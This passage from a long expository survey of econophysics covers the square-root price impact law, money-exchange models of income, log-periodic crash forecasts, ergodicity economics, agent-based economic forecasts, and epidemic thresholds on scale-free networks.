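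A fund manager can therefore keep the eigenvalues above the limit and replace the rest with their average, which makes the predicted risk of a portfolio more reliable. Economists already knew that noisy correlations mislead investors, but the physicists contributed a clear threshold for separating noise from information. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf later developed another remedy, which pulls all the measured correlations toward a simpler pattern. The physicists' work needs no theory of how traders behave, and even Gallegati and his coauthors, who criticized much of econophysics, praised it.

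### The square-root law of price impact

The best test of universality in econophysics began with a practical question. A fund that wants to buy a million shares splits the order into many small ones, and its own buying pushes the price up as it goes. The average change in price from the start of the order to the end is the price impact. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, which economists still use widely, impact is proportional to the size of the order. Measurements of large orders give something closer to

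$$I = c\,\sigma\left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{\delta}, \qquad \delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where Q is the number of shares ordered, V is the day's total trading volume, σ is the share's daily volatility and c is a number near 1. If σ is 2% and c is 0.84, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.17%, and one for 4% moves it by about 0.34%. The second half of an order adds only about 41% as much as the first half did. This is odd, because orders are anonymous and other traders can't tell which half they are seeing.

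The consulting firm Barra was selling fund managers a cost model with a square root in it in the 1990s, so the rule did not start with physicists. Physicists disagreed about whether the exponent is exactly one half in every market.

In one group of models it has to be one half. Suppose that people's intentions to sell are scarce near the current price, because anyone willing to sell there has already done so, and that they increase in proportion to the distance x above it. If the density of intended sales is Lx, a buyer who pushes the price up by x has bought

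$$Q = \int_0^x L\,y\,dy = \tfrac{1}{2}Lx^2$$

shares, so x is proportional to the square root of Q. L can differ from share to share without changing the exponent.

The impact exponent varies between shares in two rival models. The economist Xavier Gabaix built one with the physicists Gopikrishnan, Plerou and Stanley, and the physicist Doyne Farmer built the other with three colleagues. In Gabaix's model, dealers demand compensation for the risk of holding large positions, and the impact exponent equals the tail exponent of order sizes minus 1. In Farmer's, dealers set fair prices while guessing how long an order will continue, and the same formula uses the tail exponent of the number of pieces in an order. Both tail exponents are typically about 1.5, which gives an impact exponent of about one half. But a share with a tail exponent of 1.7 should have an impact exponent of 0.7.

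Gabaix and his colleagues also used the square-root relation to explain the cubic law. If an order's impact grows as the square root of its size, the price change exceeds x when the order exceeds a multiple of x². With a tail exponent of 1.5 for order sizes, the probability of such an order is proportional to $(x^2)^{-1.5}$, or 1/x³.

Earlier studies could not decide between the models. Most relied on the private records of a single firm, and their exponents ranged from 0.4 to 0.7. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, got records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated each run of consecutive purchases or sales by one account on one day as a single large order, and measured the exponent separately for every share with more than 100,000 such orders. That gave 2,299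 measurements: 942 before the exchange updated its trading system in September 2015 and 1,357 after it. (Many companies appear in both periods.)

The mean exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across the individual values. To find out how much of that spread was chance, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices with an exponent of exactly one half, keeping the real timing and sizes of the orders. The simulated measurements also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The method therefore slightly underestimates the exponent, and correcting for this brings the mean to 0.500 ± 0.002.

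They then plotted each share's impact exponent against the two tail exponents from the rival models. Both models predict a rising line, but they found no correlation. Gopikrishnan and Stanley, two of the physicists who discovered the inverse cubic law, had helped build one of the rejected models.

This test of universality could easily have failed, because the shares differed in price, liquidity and the kinds of people who traded them, and Sato and Kanazawa measured each one precisely enough to detect the variation that the rival models predicted. An average exponent of one half over pooled data would have been compatible with all three theories. Only the exponent seems to be universal, since c varies from share to share.

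The spread in the real data is slightly larger than in the simulation, which leaves room for true differences of about 0.03 between shares. Sato and Kanazawa also measured 1,293 active traders individually and got a mean of 0.493. The simulation for traders averaged 0.521, so the same correction would lower the measured mean to about 0.47. They acknowledge that the simulation is too simple to capture all of price impact, and this simplicity may explain deviations of this size.

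### Evidence from outside Tokyo

All the shares in the survey traded under the same rules, in the same country, during eight fairly calm years, and Sato and Kanazawa limit their conclusion to Tokyo. They left out rarely traded shares and days when the exchange's price limits took effect, so the survey can't show how impact behaves in a crash.

Evidence from other markets is less direct. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) examines Apple shares over 178 trading days. The American data don't identify traders, so the study reconstructs large orders from anonymous trades. A square root fits much better than a straight line or a logarithm, but the study assumes an exponent of one half rather than measuring it. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) assigns real trades at random to imaginary traders. The invented orders still follow the square-root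 law, in futures on the Eurostoxx index and in Paris shares. Relabeling purchases and sales at random removes the effect, so it is not just a by-product of volatile prices.

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports the same for Tokyo, where scrambling the traders' identities makes no difference. This suggests that the law comes from the mechanics of trading and has little to do with the plans of large investors. It also means that how the Tokyo survey defined an account matters less. But the impact of a single small order also follows a square root, which is a new puzzle.

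The exponent is now much better established than its cause. Julius Bonart proposed a simple explanation, in which an order made up of n trades moves the price about as far as a random walk typically goes in n steps, a distance that grows as the square root of n. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that impact is an average movement in the direction of the order. A random walk is as likely to go down as up, so its average movement is zero.

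## 1995 to 2026: physicists' models of income, crashes and whole economies

To explain price impact, physicists had to make assumptions about how people trade, and they had a great deal of data to test those assumptions. They had far less data outside financial markets. Stanley, who coined the word "econophysics" in 1995, hoped that large numbers of people would obey the same kinds of laws as large numbers of inanimate objects. Other physicists soon looked for such laws in incomes, stock-market crashes and eventually whole economies.

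### Random trades and the exponential distribution

Molecules in a gas pass energy to one another without changing the total. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, argued that people do the same with money when they trade, since they can't print it. In their simulation everyone starts with the same amount, say $1,000. The computer repeatedly picks two people at random and moves some money from one to the other, unless the person paying doesn't have enough.

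The average stays at $1,000, but the amounts spread out until many people have almost nothing and a few have several thousand dollars. Let P(m) be the proportion of people with m dollars. In equilibrium, trades that turn a pair with m and m′ dollars into a pair with m − Δ and m′ + Δ must be as common as trades in the opposite direction. If the rules make a trade and its reverse equally likely, then

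$$P(m)\,P(m') = P(m-\Delta)\,P(m'+\Delta)$$

so the product depends only on how much the two people have together. Among smooth distributions, only an exponential has this property:

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{T}\,e^{-m/T}$$

Here T is the average amount of money per person and corresponds to the temperature of a gas. If T is $1,000, about 39% of people have less than $500 and the richest tenth hold a third of the money, even though everyone is equally skilled and hardworking.

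Drăgulescu and Yakovenko got the same curve when they varied the size of the payments and when they added firms that borrow, hire and sell. This is a real case of universality, but it requires a trade and its reverse to be equally likely. A rule under which the loser pays a third of his money breaks that condition. If two people have $100 each, one trade leaves them with $67 and $133, and a payment back leaves them with $111 and $89, not the original $100 each. Under this rule hardly anyone ends up near zero. In *Colloquium*, a review by a physicist and an economist, Yakovenko and Rosser (2009) concede that nothing fundamental makes real economies satisfy the condition.

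### The fit to income data

Banks don't publish how much money each customer has, so physicists compared the exponential distribution with incomes on tax returns. For the United States in 1997, Yakovenko and Rosser report that it fits about 97% of the population, up to roughly $120,000 a year. A power law fits the rest. Between 1983 and 2000, the exponential part kept its shape, while the power law's exponent fell from 1.8 to 1.4 and the top group's share of total income rose from 4% to 20%. *Statistical Physics Perspective on Economic Inequality* (2023) describes the same two-part pattern up to 2018.

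The most impressive prediction is the level of inequality among families. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.5 for an exponential distribution, and 0.375 for couples if both members draw their incomes independently from that distribution. The calculation has no adjustable numbers, and its result for couples is close to the Census Bureau's figures for American families from 1947 to 1994. However, the Nordic countries have coefficients in the mid-0.20s and many Latin American countries are above 0.5, so policy and history matter a great deal.

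The exchange model describes how much money people hold, not how much they earn, so the fit does not test it. Because people rarely trade pieces of their income, Yakovenko and Rosser use another model for income, in which a person's income changes at random from year to year. If the size of the changes doesn't depend on income, incomes follow an exponential curve, as money does in the exchange model. If the changes are proportional to income, as they may be for people who live off investments, incomes follow a power law.

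The curve is also less certain than it looks. Schneider (2018), in *Revisiting the thermal and superthermal two-class distribution of incomes*, fitted several distributions to American tax data for 1998, 2003 and 2008. The physicists' exponential with a power-law tail fit better than a lognormal with a power-law tail, which is closer to what economists usually assume. A mixture of exponential, lognormal and power law fit better than either, even on measures that penalize extra constants. The exponential accounts for 59 to 67% of incomes in that mixture, whereas physicists had claimed more than 90%. The mixture also looks straight on the physicists' graphs for incomes up to $100,000, so they could not have detected the difference by eye.

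Economists also handled this poorly. Schneider notes that one of them showed in 1959 that incomes were not lognormal, and that most of the profession ignored the finding.

### "Worrying trends in econophysics"

"Worrying Trends in Econophysics" (2006) is a critique by the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod. All four were sympathetic to econophysics and critical of mainstream economics. They praised the physicists' work on financial data but made four complaints: econophysicists didn't know the earlier economics literature, used weak statistical methods, expected to find universal laws everywhere, and built models in which people exchange things but nobody produces anything.

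The exchange models support the first complaint. The sociologist John Angle had published a very similar model in 1986, but physicists learned of it only in 2005, when Lux told them. Eleonora Bennati had published another such model in Italian journals in 1988. Mandelbrot had considered the gas analogy in 1960 and dropped it because it doesn't produce Pareto's power law. Schneider's results support the second complaint.

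The complaint about production has to be stated carefully, because a transaction does conserve money. Suppose a gardener pays a barber $10, the barber pays a piano teacher $10, and the teacher pays the gardener $10. They still have $10 between them, but together they have earned $30. If they do this twice a week instead of once, their weekly income doubles. Conservation of money therefore doesn't limit income, and a model that tracks only money can't explain why some countries are ten times richer than others.

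Even money is conserved only if it is defined in a particular way. When a bank lends someone $1,000, it adds $1,000 to her account, which economists count as new money. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko count her debt as negative money, so the total stays the same, but they admit that suitable statistics are then hard to find. They also warned in 2000 that money is only one part of wealth and that material goods are not conserved. The critics' objection is therefore decisive against the exchange model as a theory of income, although its inventors had not quite presented it as one. Schneider adds that an exponential distribution does not require a conservation law, because a constant average and a lower limit of zero can be enough.

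In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist Joseph McCauley agreed with parts of the critique. He called conservation of money "a silly assumption" for a modern economy, where banks create money through credit, and said most of the leading groups in econophysics didn't assume it. He also agreed that physicists had no good reason to expect universal exponents in social life. But he rejected the advice to learn from economics, and wrote that econophysicists were safer ignoring the standard textbooks. That is a poor answer to the first complaint, because physicists had missed Angle's work by ignoring other people's research, and his work was not in any standard textbook.

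Shalizi thought all four complaints were fair. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* he pointed out that none of the achievements the four economists praised used the distinctive ideas of theoretical physics. Economists could have done the same work, he wrote, if they had read better books on random processes. In *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* (2016), Ormerod found that the first two problems persisted and that the field still had little influence on economists or policy makers. He blamed this partly on physicists' belief that good science wins recognition whether or not it addresses what policy makers need.

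### Predicting crashes

Sornette and his colleagues forecast crashes by applying a form of hyperbolic growth to prices. They argue that traders imitate one another, so a rising price attracts buyers and then rises faster. In their formula, the logarithm of the price climbs ever more steeply toward a critical date and oscillates around that path in "log-periodic" waves, which shorten by a constant factor. If peaks come 16, 8 and 4 months before the critical date, the next comes 2 months before it. The bubble should end near the critical date, either in a crash or in slower growth. The formula has seven adjustable constants, including the critical date, which was also adjustable in von Foerster's equation.

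Physicists were among the first critics. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters, Bouchaud and colleagues saw no convincing theory behind the idea. They also disclosed that a log-periodic analysis had predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds for the end of May 1995, which did not happen. Sornette and Johansen defended the method in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001) with 20 major cases and out-of-sample tests on 20 years of Hong Kong share prices, though they said the problem was "still in its infancy".

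Much of the published evidence came from crashes that had already happened, and *The timing of the popping* (2016) complains that earlier studies reported only successful predictions. Sornette's group recognized the problem and designed a good remedy. From November 2009 they wrote down forecasts, kept them secret for about six months, and at once published a digital fingerprint of each file, a string of characters that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. They could not quietly revise or drop a forecast that failed. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, gave these windows, each with a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble:

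| Asset | Window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stalled at about that time; an 11% fall followed about a month after the window |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had already slowed one to two months before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall began inside the window |
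| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall began inside the window, followed by a strong recovery |

The group counted Brazil and gold as successes and cotton as a partial one, but they had not defined success in advance, which they acknowledged they would have liked to do. Gold's wider window, with a stated probability of 90%, was almost 11 months long, and all four of the wider windows opened before the forecasts came out. The end of a bubble also did not rule out much higher prices later. By September 2011 gold was more than 50% above the peak that supposedly ended its bubble.

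In November 2010, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) published a larger set in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, naming 27 bubbles and giving windows for 25 of them. They later gave at least 15 of the windows their best score and at least three their worst, but called the scores "somewhat subjective". The successes were not separate, because markets around the world dipped together, giving about 20 of the 25 assets a major correction within three days of the last data in the analysis. The researchers counted the NASDAQ-100 index as a hit, although it was higher in February 2011 than before the dip.

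The scores lack a comparison with chance. If an index falls by 5% or more three times a year on average, at random moments, a two-month window picked at random has about a 40% chance of containing the start of such a fall.

Tests by others are mostly discouraging. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010) cites a study of the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, in which 229 periods were followed by a crash within a year and the method flagged only 65 of them. *On the nature of the stock market* treated each day's fit as a forecast and found too many false alarms and only a limited advantage. The group's best-known success came in 2015. In *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, Sornette, Demos and colleagues describe real-time warnings from their automated system about Chinese shares, which fell by almost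 a third within four weeks that summer. One success can't establish how often the warnings are right. Spotting that a price is rising unsustainably may well be easier than predicting when the rise will end.

### One bet and two averages

The physicist Ole Peters believes that economics made a more basic mistake. In *Nature Physics* in 2019 he argued that economists average over everything that could happen to a person, even though each person lives through only one sequence of events. Physicists call a process ergodic if averaging over many copies of a system gives the same answer as following one copy for a long time. Wealth usually isn't ergodic, so Peters proposes an alternative he calls ergodicity economics.

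In a simple bet, a player's money grows by 50% if a coin lands heads and shrinks by 40% if it lands tails. If she starts with $100, she has either $150 or $60 after one flip, an average of $105. After 100 flips, the average over all possible players is about $13,150. But one head and one tail multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

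Economists since Daniel Bernoulli have explained that a sensible person might refuse this bet because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. Bernoulli took utility to be the logarithm of wealth, and maximizing its average leads to the same choices as maximizing long-run growth. Peters derives the logarithm from the way gains multiply, not from psychology, which implies that people would stop avoiding risk when bets add or subtract fixed sums.

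John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, had worked out in 1956 how much a gambler should stake to make her money grow fastest. In this bet she should stake a quarter of her money each time, and it then grows by about 0.6% a round. Thorp used Kelly's rule in casinos and on Wall Street, and Samuelson spent years objecting that not everyone wants the fastest growth.

The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied to Peters in *Nature Physics* in 2020. They argued that expected utility theory does not assume that wealth is ergodic, and that it applies equally to a choice made only once, where there is no long run to average over. They also argued that Peters's theory conflicts with evidence about how people choose. For example, many people refuse a single coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100, but someone with $50,000 who wanted their wealth to grow as fast as possible,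 as Peters's theory assumes, would accept it.

Experiments partly support Peters's claims about behavior. In Copenhagen, David Meder and colleagues (2021) had 18 people gamble with real money on two days. On one day the bets added or subtracted fixed amounts, and on the other they multiplied the player's wealth. The players were more cautious with the multiplicative bets, roughly as Peters predicts, though 18 people is a small sample. In Brussels, Arne Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2022) found that time pressure changed people's choices between multiplicative bets but not between additive ones. These results show that people respond to how gains accumulate. They don't show that economists had overlooked the difference between additive and multiplicative gains, and the history of Kelly's rule suggests that they hadn't.

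### Bouchaud's verdict and models of whole economies

In his 2019 essay *Econophysics*, Bouchaud asked whether the field was still on the fringe after 30 years. He had every reason to be generous, but he thought it had produced many papers, perhaps not that many very good ones, and "certainly too much" very bad work. He also thought its impact on mainstream economics was very small. His assessment is close to Ormerod's earlier one.

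He was just as critical of the specialists. Robert Lucas had declared in 2003 that economists had solved the central problem of preventing depressions. Jean-Claude Trichet, who led the European Central Bank through the 2008 crisis, said afterwards that the available models had failed to predict it and seemed unable to explain it. The standard models described small fluctuations around a stable equilibrium, so they were poorly suited to representing an economy that breaks down from within.

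Bouchaud expected physicists and economists to converge on agent-based models, which simulate many people or firms that follow stated rules. The money-exchange simulations are a very simple example. Later models include production, wages, banks and bankruptcies, and some produce booms and crises without any outside shock. But a modeler can choose among a huge number of plausible rules, so producing a realistic-looking crisis is only weak evidence that a model's rules are right.

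Forecasts are a harder test. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna, Cars Hommes and two colleagues published a model of the Austrian economy that used national accounts, census data and business records to simulate millions of people and firms. Its forecasts competed with those of the standard statistical and equilibrium models in out-of-sample tests, though it took far more data and work than they did.

In May 2020 an Oxford team that included Anton Pichler, the economist François Lafond and the physicist Doyne Farmer forecast how far the first COVID-19 lockdown would reduce British output. They began with an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. They used lists of occupations to determine which people could work from home and which industries would stay open. In their day-by-day simulation, each industry produced as much as its customers ordered, unless it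 ran short of workers or used up its stock of something it needed.

The traditional version of such a model treats every input as essential, so a steelworks would have to stop if it could no longer buy restaurant meals. At the other extreme, a model in which any input can replace any other would let the steelworks make steel without iron. The team asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without for a couple of months, and built the answers into the model. The assumption about which inputs were essential greatly affected how far the shock spread.

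They predicted that output in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official figure was 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions and financial firms was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England's scenario implied about 30%.

The forecast covered only one quarter in one country, and some of its accuracy must be luck. The task also suited the method, because the government had announced which businesses had to close and the team didn't need to predict that. But the team published the number in advance, and it was precise enough that a miss would have been obvious. The model contains very little physics compared with the exchange models, but unlike them it includes production, and people who knew the industries supplied the details that decided the result.

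## Since 2001: scale-free networks and the vanishing epidemic threshold

Physicists who began to model epidemics on networks around 2000 had no record of who meets whom, so they assumed a shape for the network. The Oxford team, by contrast, could look up which British industries buy from one another. The physicists' best-known result is that some networks have no epidemic threshold, which would mean that an infection can spread through them however weakly contagious it is.

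A network consists of nodes, such as people or computers, and links between them. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that the number of links per web page follows a power law. They explained it by preferential attachment, the tendency of new pages to link to popular ones. In such a network, called scale-free, the share of nodes with exactly k links is proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$, usually with γ between 2 and 3. Most nodes have few links, while a few hubs have a very large number.

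In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani set out to explain a puzzle about computer viruses. They analyzed 814 viruses that the magazine *Virus Bulletin* had tracked from 1996 to 2000. The viruses typically survived for 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software usually came out within days or weeks, and even the successful ones infected only a tiny share of computers. In standard epidemic theory, this combination would require every successful virus to be just above the epidemic threshold, which would be a strange coincidence.

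### Deriving the threshold

They used a model in which nodes that recover can catch the infection again. Let λ be the rate at which the infection passes along a link, measured so that an infection lasts one unit of time on average. Let $\rho_k$ be the infected share of nodes with k links, and Θ the chance that a link leads to an infected node. Then

$$\frac{d\rho_k}{dt} = -\rho_k + \lambda k\,(1-\rho_k)\,\Theta$$

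The first term is recovery and the second is new infection. A link is ten times as likely to lead to a node with ten links as to a node with one, so Θ has to weight nodes by their links:

$$\Theta = \frac{\sum_k k\,P(k)\,\rho_k}{\langle k\rangle}$$

where P(k) is the share of nodes with k links and angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. While the infection is rare, $1-\rho_k$ is almost 1, so in a steady state $\rho_k$ is about λkΘ. Putting this into the formula for Θ gives $\Theta = \lambda\Theta\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$. The infection just sustains itself when λ equals

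$$\lambda_c = \frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle}$$

The threshold is the mean number of contacts divided by the mean squared number. Suppose that γ is 2.5, that everyone has at least one contact, and that the largest number of contacts is K. Treating k as continuous,

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\int_1^K k^{-1.5}\,dk}{\int_1^K k^{-0.5}\,dk} = \frac{2\,(1-K^{-1/2})}{2\,(K^{1/2}-1)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

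The threshold is 0.1 if the largest number of contacts, K, is 100, and 0.01 if K is 10,000. The mean number of contacts rises only from 2.7 to 3.0, so a modeler who used only the mean would put the threshold at about 0.35 in both cases. In an infinite network, K has no limit and the threshold is zero.

The same equations imply that a weakly contagious infection persists in very few nodes. With γ = 3 and at least three links per node, the infected share is about $2e^{-1/(3\lambda)}$, which is 0.25% when λ is 0.05 and three in a million when λ is 0.025. A virus could therefore survive at a low level without any coincidence, and simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes gave consistent results.

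The evidence from actual computer viruses was weaker than the mathematics. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued that e-mail contacts must have essentially the same structure as the Internet, because e-mail travels over it. But the cables between computers don't determine who writes to whom. They also pointed out that the number of surviving strains fell exponentially, as in their simulations, but that would happen in any model where strains die out at a constant rate.

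### Vaccination and the older formula

Vaccinating a random share g of the nodes has the same effect on the threshold condition as reducing λ to λ(1 − g), so the share that has to be immune is 1 − λ_c/λ. If λ is 0.2, this is 50% for a threshold of 0.1 and 95% for a threshold of 0.01. If the threshold is zero, everyone has to be immune. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that random vaccination fails on scale-free networks even at unrealistically high coverage, while vaccinating the most connected nodes works very well. For γ = 3, the later review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the share of most connected nodes that has to be vaccinated as about $e^{-2/(m\lambda)}$, where m is the smallest number of links a node has. With m = 3 and λ = 0.2, vaccinating the top 3.6% would be enough.

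*Testing the hypothesis of preferential attachment in social network formation* (2015) points out that random vaccination couldn't eradicate any disease if contacts followed the simplest models of preferential attachment. Mass vaccination of children has eliminated measles from many countries, so the contacts that spread measles can't form a network of that kind.

Epidemiologists already had the threshold formula, since R0 equals 1 at exactly the physicists' threshold in May and Anderson's 1987 formula for partner change. The 2001 paper did not cite their work. May (2006), in *Network structure and the biology of populations*, adds that epidemiologists had stressed the advantage of targeting highly connected people since the mid-1980s. He praises much of physicists' work in biology, but complains that some of them cite papers in theoretical biology without reading them and then repeat the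 work.

The physicists added the case in which the variance has no limit. They also contributed a way to find hubs without asking anyone how many partners they have. The physicist Reuven Cohen and his colleagues proposed picking people at random and vaccinating one randomly chosen contact of each. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people have one partner each, the other ten have 20 each, and partners meet at random. A person picked at random has a 10% chance of being one of the ten most active, but a randomly chosen partner of that person has about a 69% chance.

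### Finite populations

May and Alun Lloyd pointed out in 2001 that real populations are finite, so the largest number of contacts is also finite and the threshold is above zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani accepted this in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, but replied that the threshold could still be very low. By their formula, a network of 10,000 nodes with γ = 2.5 has a threshold about seven times lower than a network in which every node has the average number of links.

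That formula assumes that the largest hub keeps growing with the network. With γ = 2.5, the largest hub in a network of N nodes has about $N^{2/3}$ contacts, which is 100 for a thousand nodes, 10,000 for a million, and 4 million for the world's 8 billion people. A website can have that many links, but nobody has that many sexual partners, so the power law for sexual contacts must end well below 4 million.

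The distinction mattered because some physicists applied the result to HIV. Dezső and Barabási (2002) wrote that restoring a threshold requires making the variance finite, and proposed concentrating treatment on the hubs. According to May, Barabási also concluded in a popular book that HIV might pose problems that are effectively impossible to overcome. May calls this an "alarming misunderstanding" and shows that even in an infinite population with γ = 3, a weakly contagious infection reaches so few people that the result looks much like an ordinary epidemic below its threshold.

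### Partner numbers in Sweden, Uganda and the United States

Researchers needed data to tell whether the variance was even close to infinite. In *The Web of Human Sexual Contacts*, Liljeros, Edling and colleagues (2001) used a 1996 survey in which 2,810 Swedes reported how many sexual partners they had had. The team included Stanley, whose group had measured the inverse cubic law in share prices. The team plotted on logarithmic axes the share of people with more than a given number of partners in the past year, saw a straight line, and concluded that the network was scale-free. They wrote that measures against an epidemic "must be radically different" for such networks.

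Their tail exponents were 2.54 for women and 2.31 for men. γ is larger by one, so it was 3.54 for women and 3.31 for men. Both are above 3, so by their own estimates the variance is finite and the threshold does not vanish. Only their figure for men's lifetime partners, a γ of 2.6, was clearly below 3. Lifetime totals are a poor guide to transmission, though, because someone who catches an infection at 40 can't pass it back to a partner from twenty years earlier.

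Jones and Handcock (2003), in *An assessment of preferential attachment as a mechanism for human sexual network formation*, reanalyzed the Swedish data together with surveys from the United States and the Rakai district of Uganda. They calculated which exponent made the reported partner numbers most probable under preferential attachment, instead of drawing a line through the tail.

| Survey | Estimate of γ | 95% interval | HIV prevalence |
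|---|---|---|---|
| Rakai, women | 17.0 | 12.6 to 25.2 | about 16% |
| Rakai, men | 5.4 | 4.3 to 6.5 | about 16% |
| Sweden, women | 4.2 | 3.6 to 5.2 | under 1% |
| Sweden, men | 3.3 | 3.0 to 3.6 | under 1% |
| United States, women | 3.8 | 3.3 to 4.6 | under 1% |
| United States, men | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.3 | under 1% |

Only the interval for American men includes values below 3, and for them a distribution without a power-law tail fit better. The district with by far the most HIV had the fewest people with very many partners, so the tail of this distribution can't be the main driver of HIV epidemics. Epidemiologists were already studying other causes, such as partnerships that overlap in time.

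In *Social networks*, published in *Nature*, Jones and Handcock (2003) calculated that the uncertainty in the Swedish exponents was six times what Liljeros and colleagues had reported. They warned that claims that there was no epidemic threshold could jeopardize campaigns against sexually transmitted infections. If no threshold existed, condoms and drugs that make people less infectious could never eliminate a disease.

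Liljeros and colleagues replied in the same issue that the two sets of exponents matched after allowing for the difference of one, and that their critics had ignored the lifetime data. They also denied ever claiming that the threshold was infinitely low, and said that any real threshold would still be very low. The physicists' practical advice was sound, but they agreed that public health strategy did not need a radical change, because many countries already targeted high-risk behavior and traced contacts.

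Liljeros later helped to test the idea on recorded contacts. In *Simulated Epidemics in an Empirical Spatiotemporal Network of 50,185 Sexual Contacts*, Rocha, Liljeros and Holme (2011) simulated infections in a network of contacts in high-end prostitution, where one would expect hubs. They found "well-defined, rather high epidemic thresholds".

Researchers still use the ratio of mean to mean square. In *Epidemic thresholds across sexual behavior groups in the UK Biobank*, Arutkin and Vallée (2026) calculate a closely related threshold from the lifetime partner numbers of 405,740 British people and compare men and women with male or female partners. They treat the result as an index of how susceptible each group's network is, which is a more cautious use of lifetime data.

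### How rare are scale-free networks?

By the 2010s researchers had described hundreds of networks as scale-free, often after looking at a plot. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) tested nearly 1,000 real networks from many fields, whether or not anyone had called them scale-free. They used methods for fitting power laws that Clauset had helped develop. Only about 4% of the networks met their strictest definition, which requires an exponent between 2 and 3. For most of the networks, a lognormal distribution fit as well as a power law or better. The evidence for scale-free structure was somewhat stronger in some biological and technological networks.

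Physicists and mathematicians objected to the definition. Ivan Voitalov and his colleagues allowed nodes with few links to depart from the power law, because the theory concerns only the tail, and found that scale-free networks are not rare. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) applied a test from the physics of critical points. If a network is a finite piece of something scale-free, smaller random samples of it should have the same distribution after rescaling for their size. Many real networks passed. The argument about methods continues in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026), which examines errors that arise when a computer chooses where the tail begins.

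Much of this dispute is about what "scale-free" should mean, which matters little for epidemics. The threshold depends on the mean and mean square of the number of contacts per person in an actual population, and a lognormal distribution with a few very active people can give almost the same threshold as a power law. But Broido and Clauset's result undermines the claim that scale-free structure is universal, so a modeler who knows nothing about a network has no good reason to assume a γ between 2 and 3.

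### An error in the approximation

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had also made a mathematical mistake. In their longer paper of 2001, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, they calculated that the threshold returns when γ is above 3. With γ = 4 and a minimum of three links per node, their formula gives a threshold of 1/6. They had simulated a scale-free network only for γ = 3, but other physicists later treated the result as established and extended it to sexual contacts between men and women.

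The mathematicians Chatterjee and Durrett (2009) proved it wrong in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions have critical value 0*. They studied the same kind of infection, which nodes can catch repeatedly, on random networks with γ above 3. For any λ above zero, an infection that starts in every node persists in a fixed share of them for a time that grows almost exponentially with network size. The threshold is therefore zero for these exponents too.

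A hub and its neighbors can keep an infection going by themselves. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a hub has 10,000 contacts. While the hub is infected, about 900 of its neighbors are infected at any time. When the hub recovers, these neighbors transmit the infection to it at a combined rate of about 90 per average infection period, so one of them normally reinfects it within about a ninetieth of that period. The physicists' equation leaves this out because it uses the same Θ for every link, although the neighbors of an infected hub are far more likely than other nodes to be infected.

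A hub needs roughly 1/λ² contacts or more to sustain an infection in this way. The threshold vanishes because the largest hub keeps growing as the network grows, which happens for any power law, not just those with an exponent between 2 and 3.

The mistake has limited practical importance. If infection makes nodes immune, as measles does, a hub can't be reinfected, and the threshold returns when γ is above 3. Even where the threshold is zero, few nodes may be infected. For γ = 4, Chatterjee and Durrett proved that the infected share falls at a rate between the third and the fifth power of λ, so halving a small λ cuts the share by a factor of between 8 and 32. But the physicists' approximation, though right for γ below 3, was wrong above it, and physicists were still extending it in 2008. Noam Berger and his colleagues had shown in 2005 that the threshold is zero on networks grown by preferential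 attachment with exponents of 3 or more. Chatterjee and Durrett's proof starts from an observation Berger and his colleagues made, that a single hub can sustain an infection.

### Air travel

Vespignani stayed in epidemiology and helped build some of its most useful models of how diseases cross borders. In 1985 the mathematician Leonid Rvachev and the biostatistician Ira Longini had already modeled the 1968 influenza pandemic using air traffic between 52 cities. Physicists later built much larger models of this kind. In 2004 Lars Hufnagel, Dirk Brockmann and Theo Geisel simulated the spread of SARS through the 500 largest airports, and in 2006 Vittoria Colizza, Vespignani and two colleagues published a model with about 3,100 airports.

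In September 2009 Vespignani's group published a forecast for the new swine flu. They had estimated its R0 at about 1.75 from the dates it reached different countries. They predicted that it could peak in the northern hemisphere in October or November, well before the usual flu season and before most people could be vaccinated. In the United States it peaked in late October.

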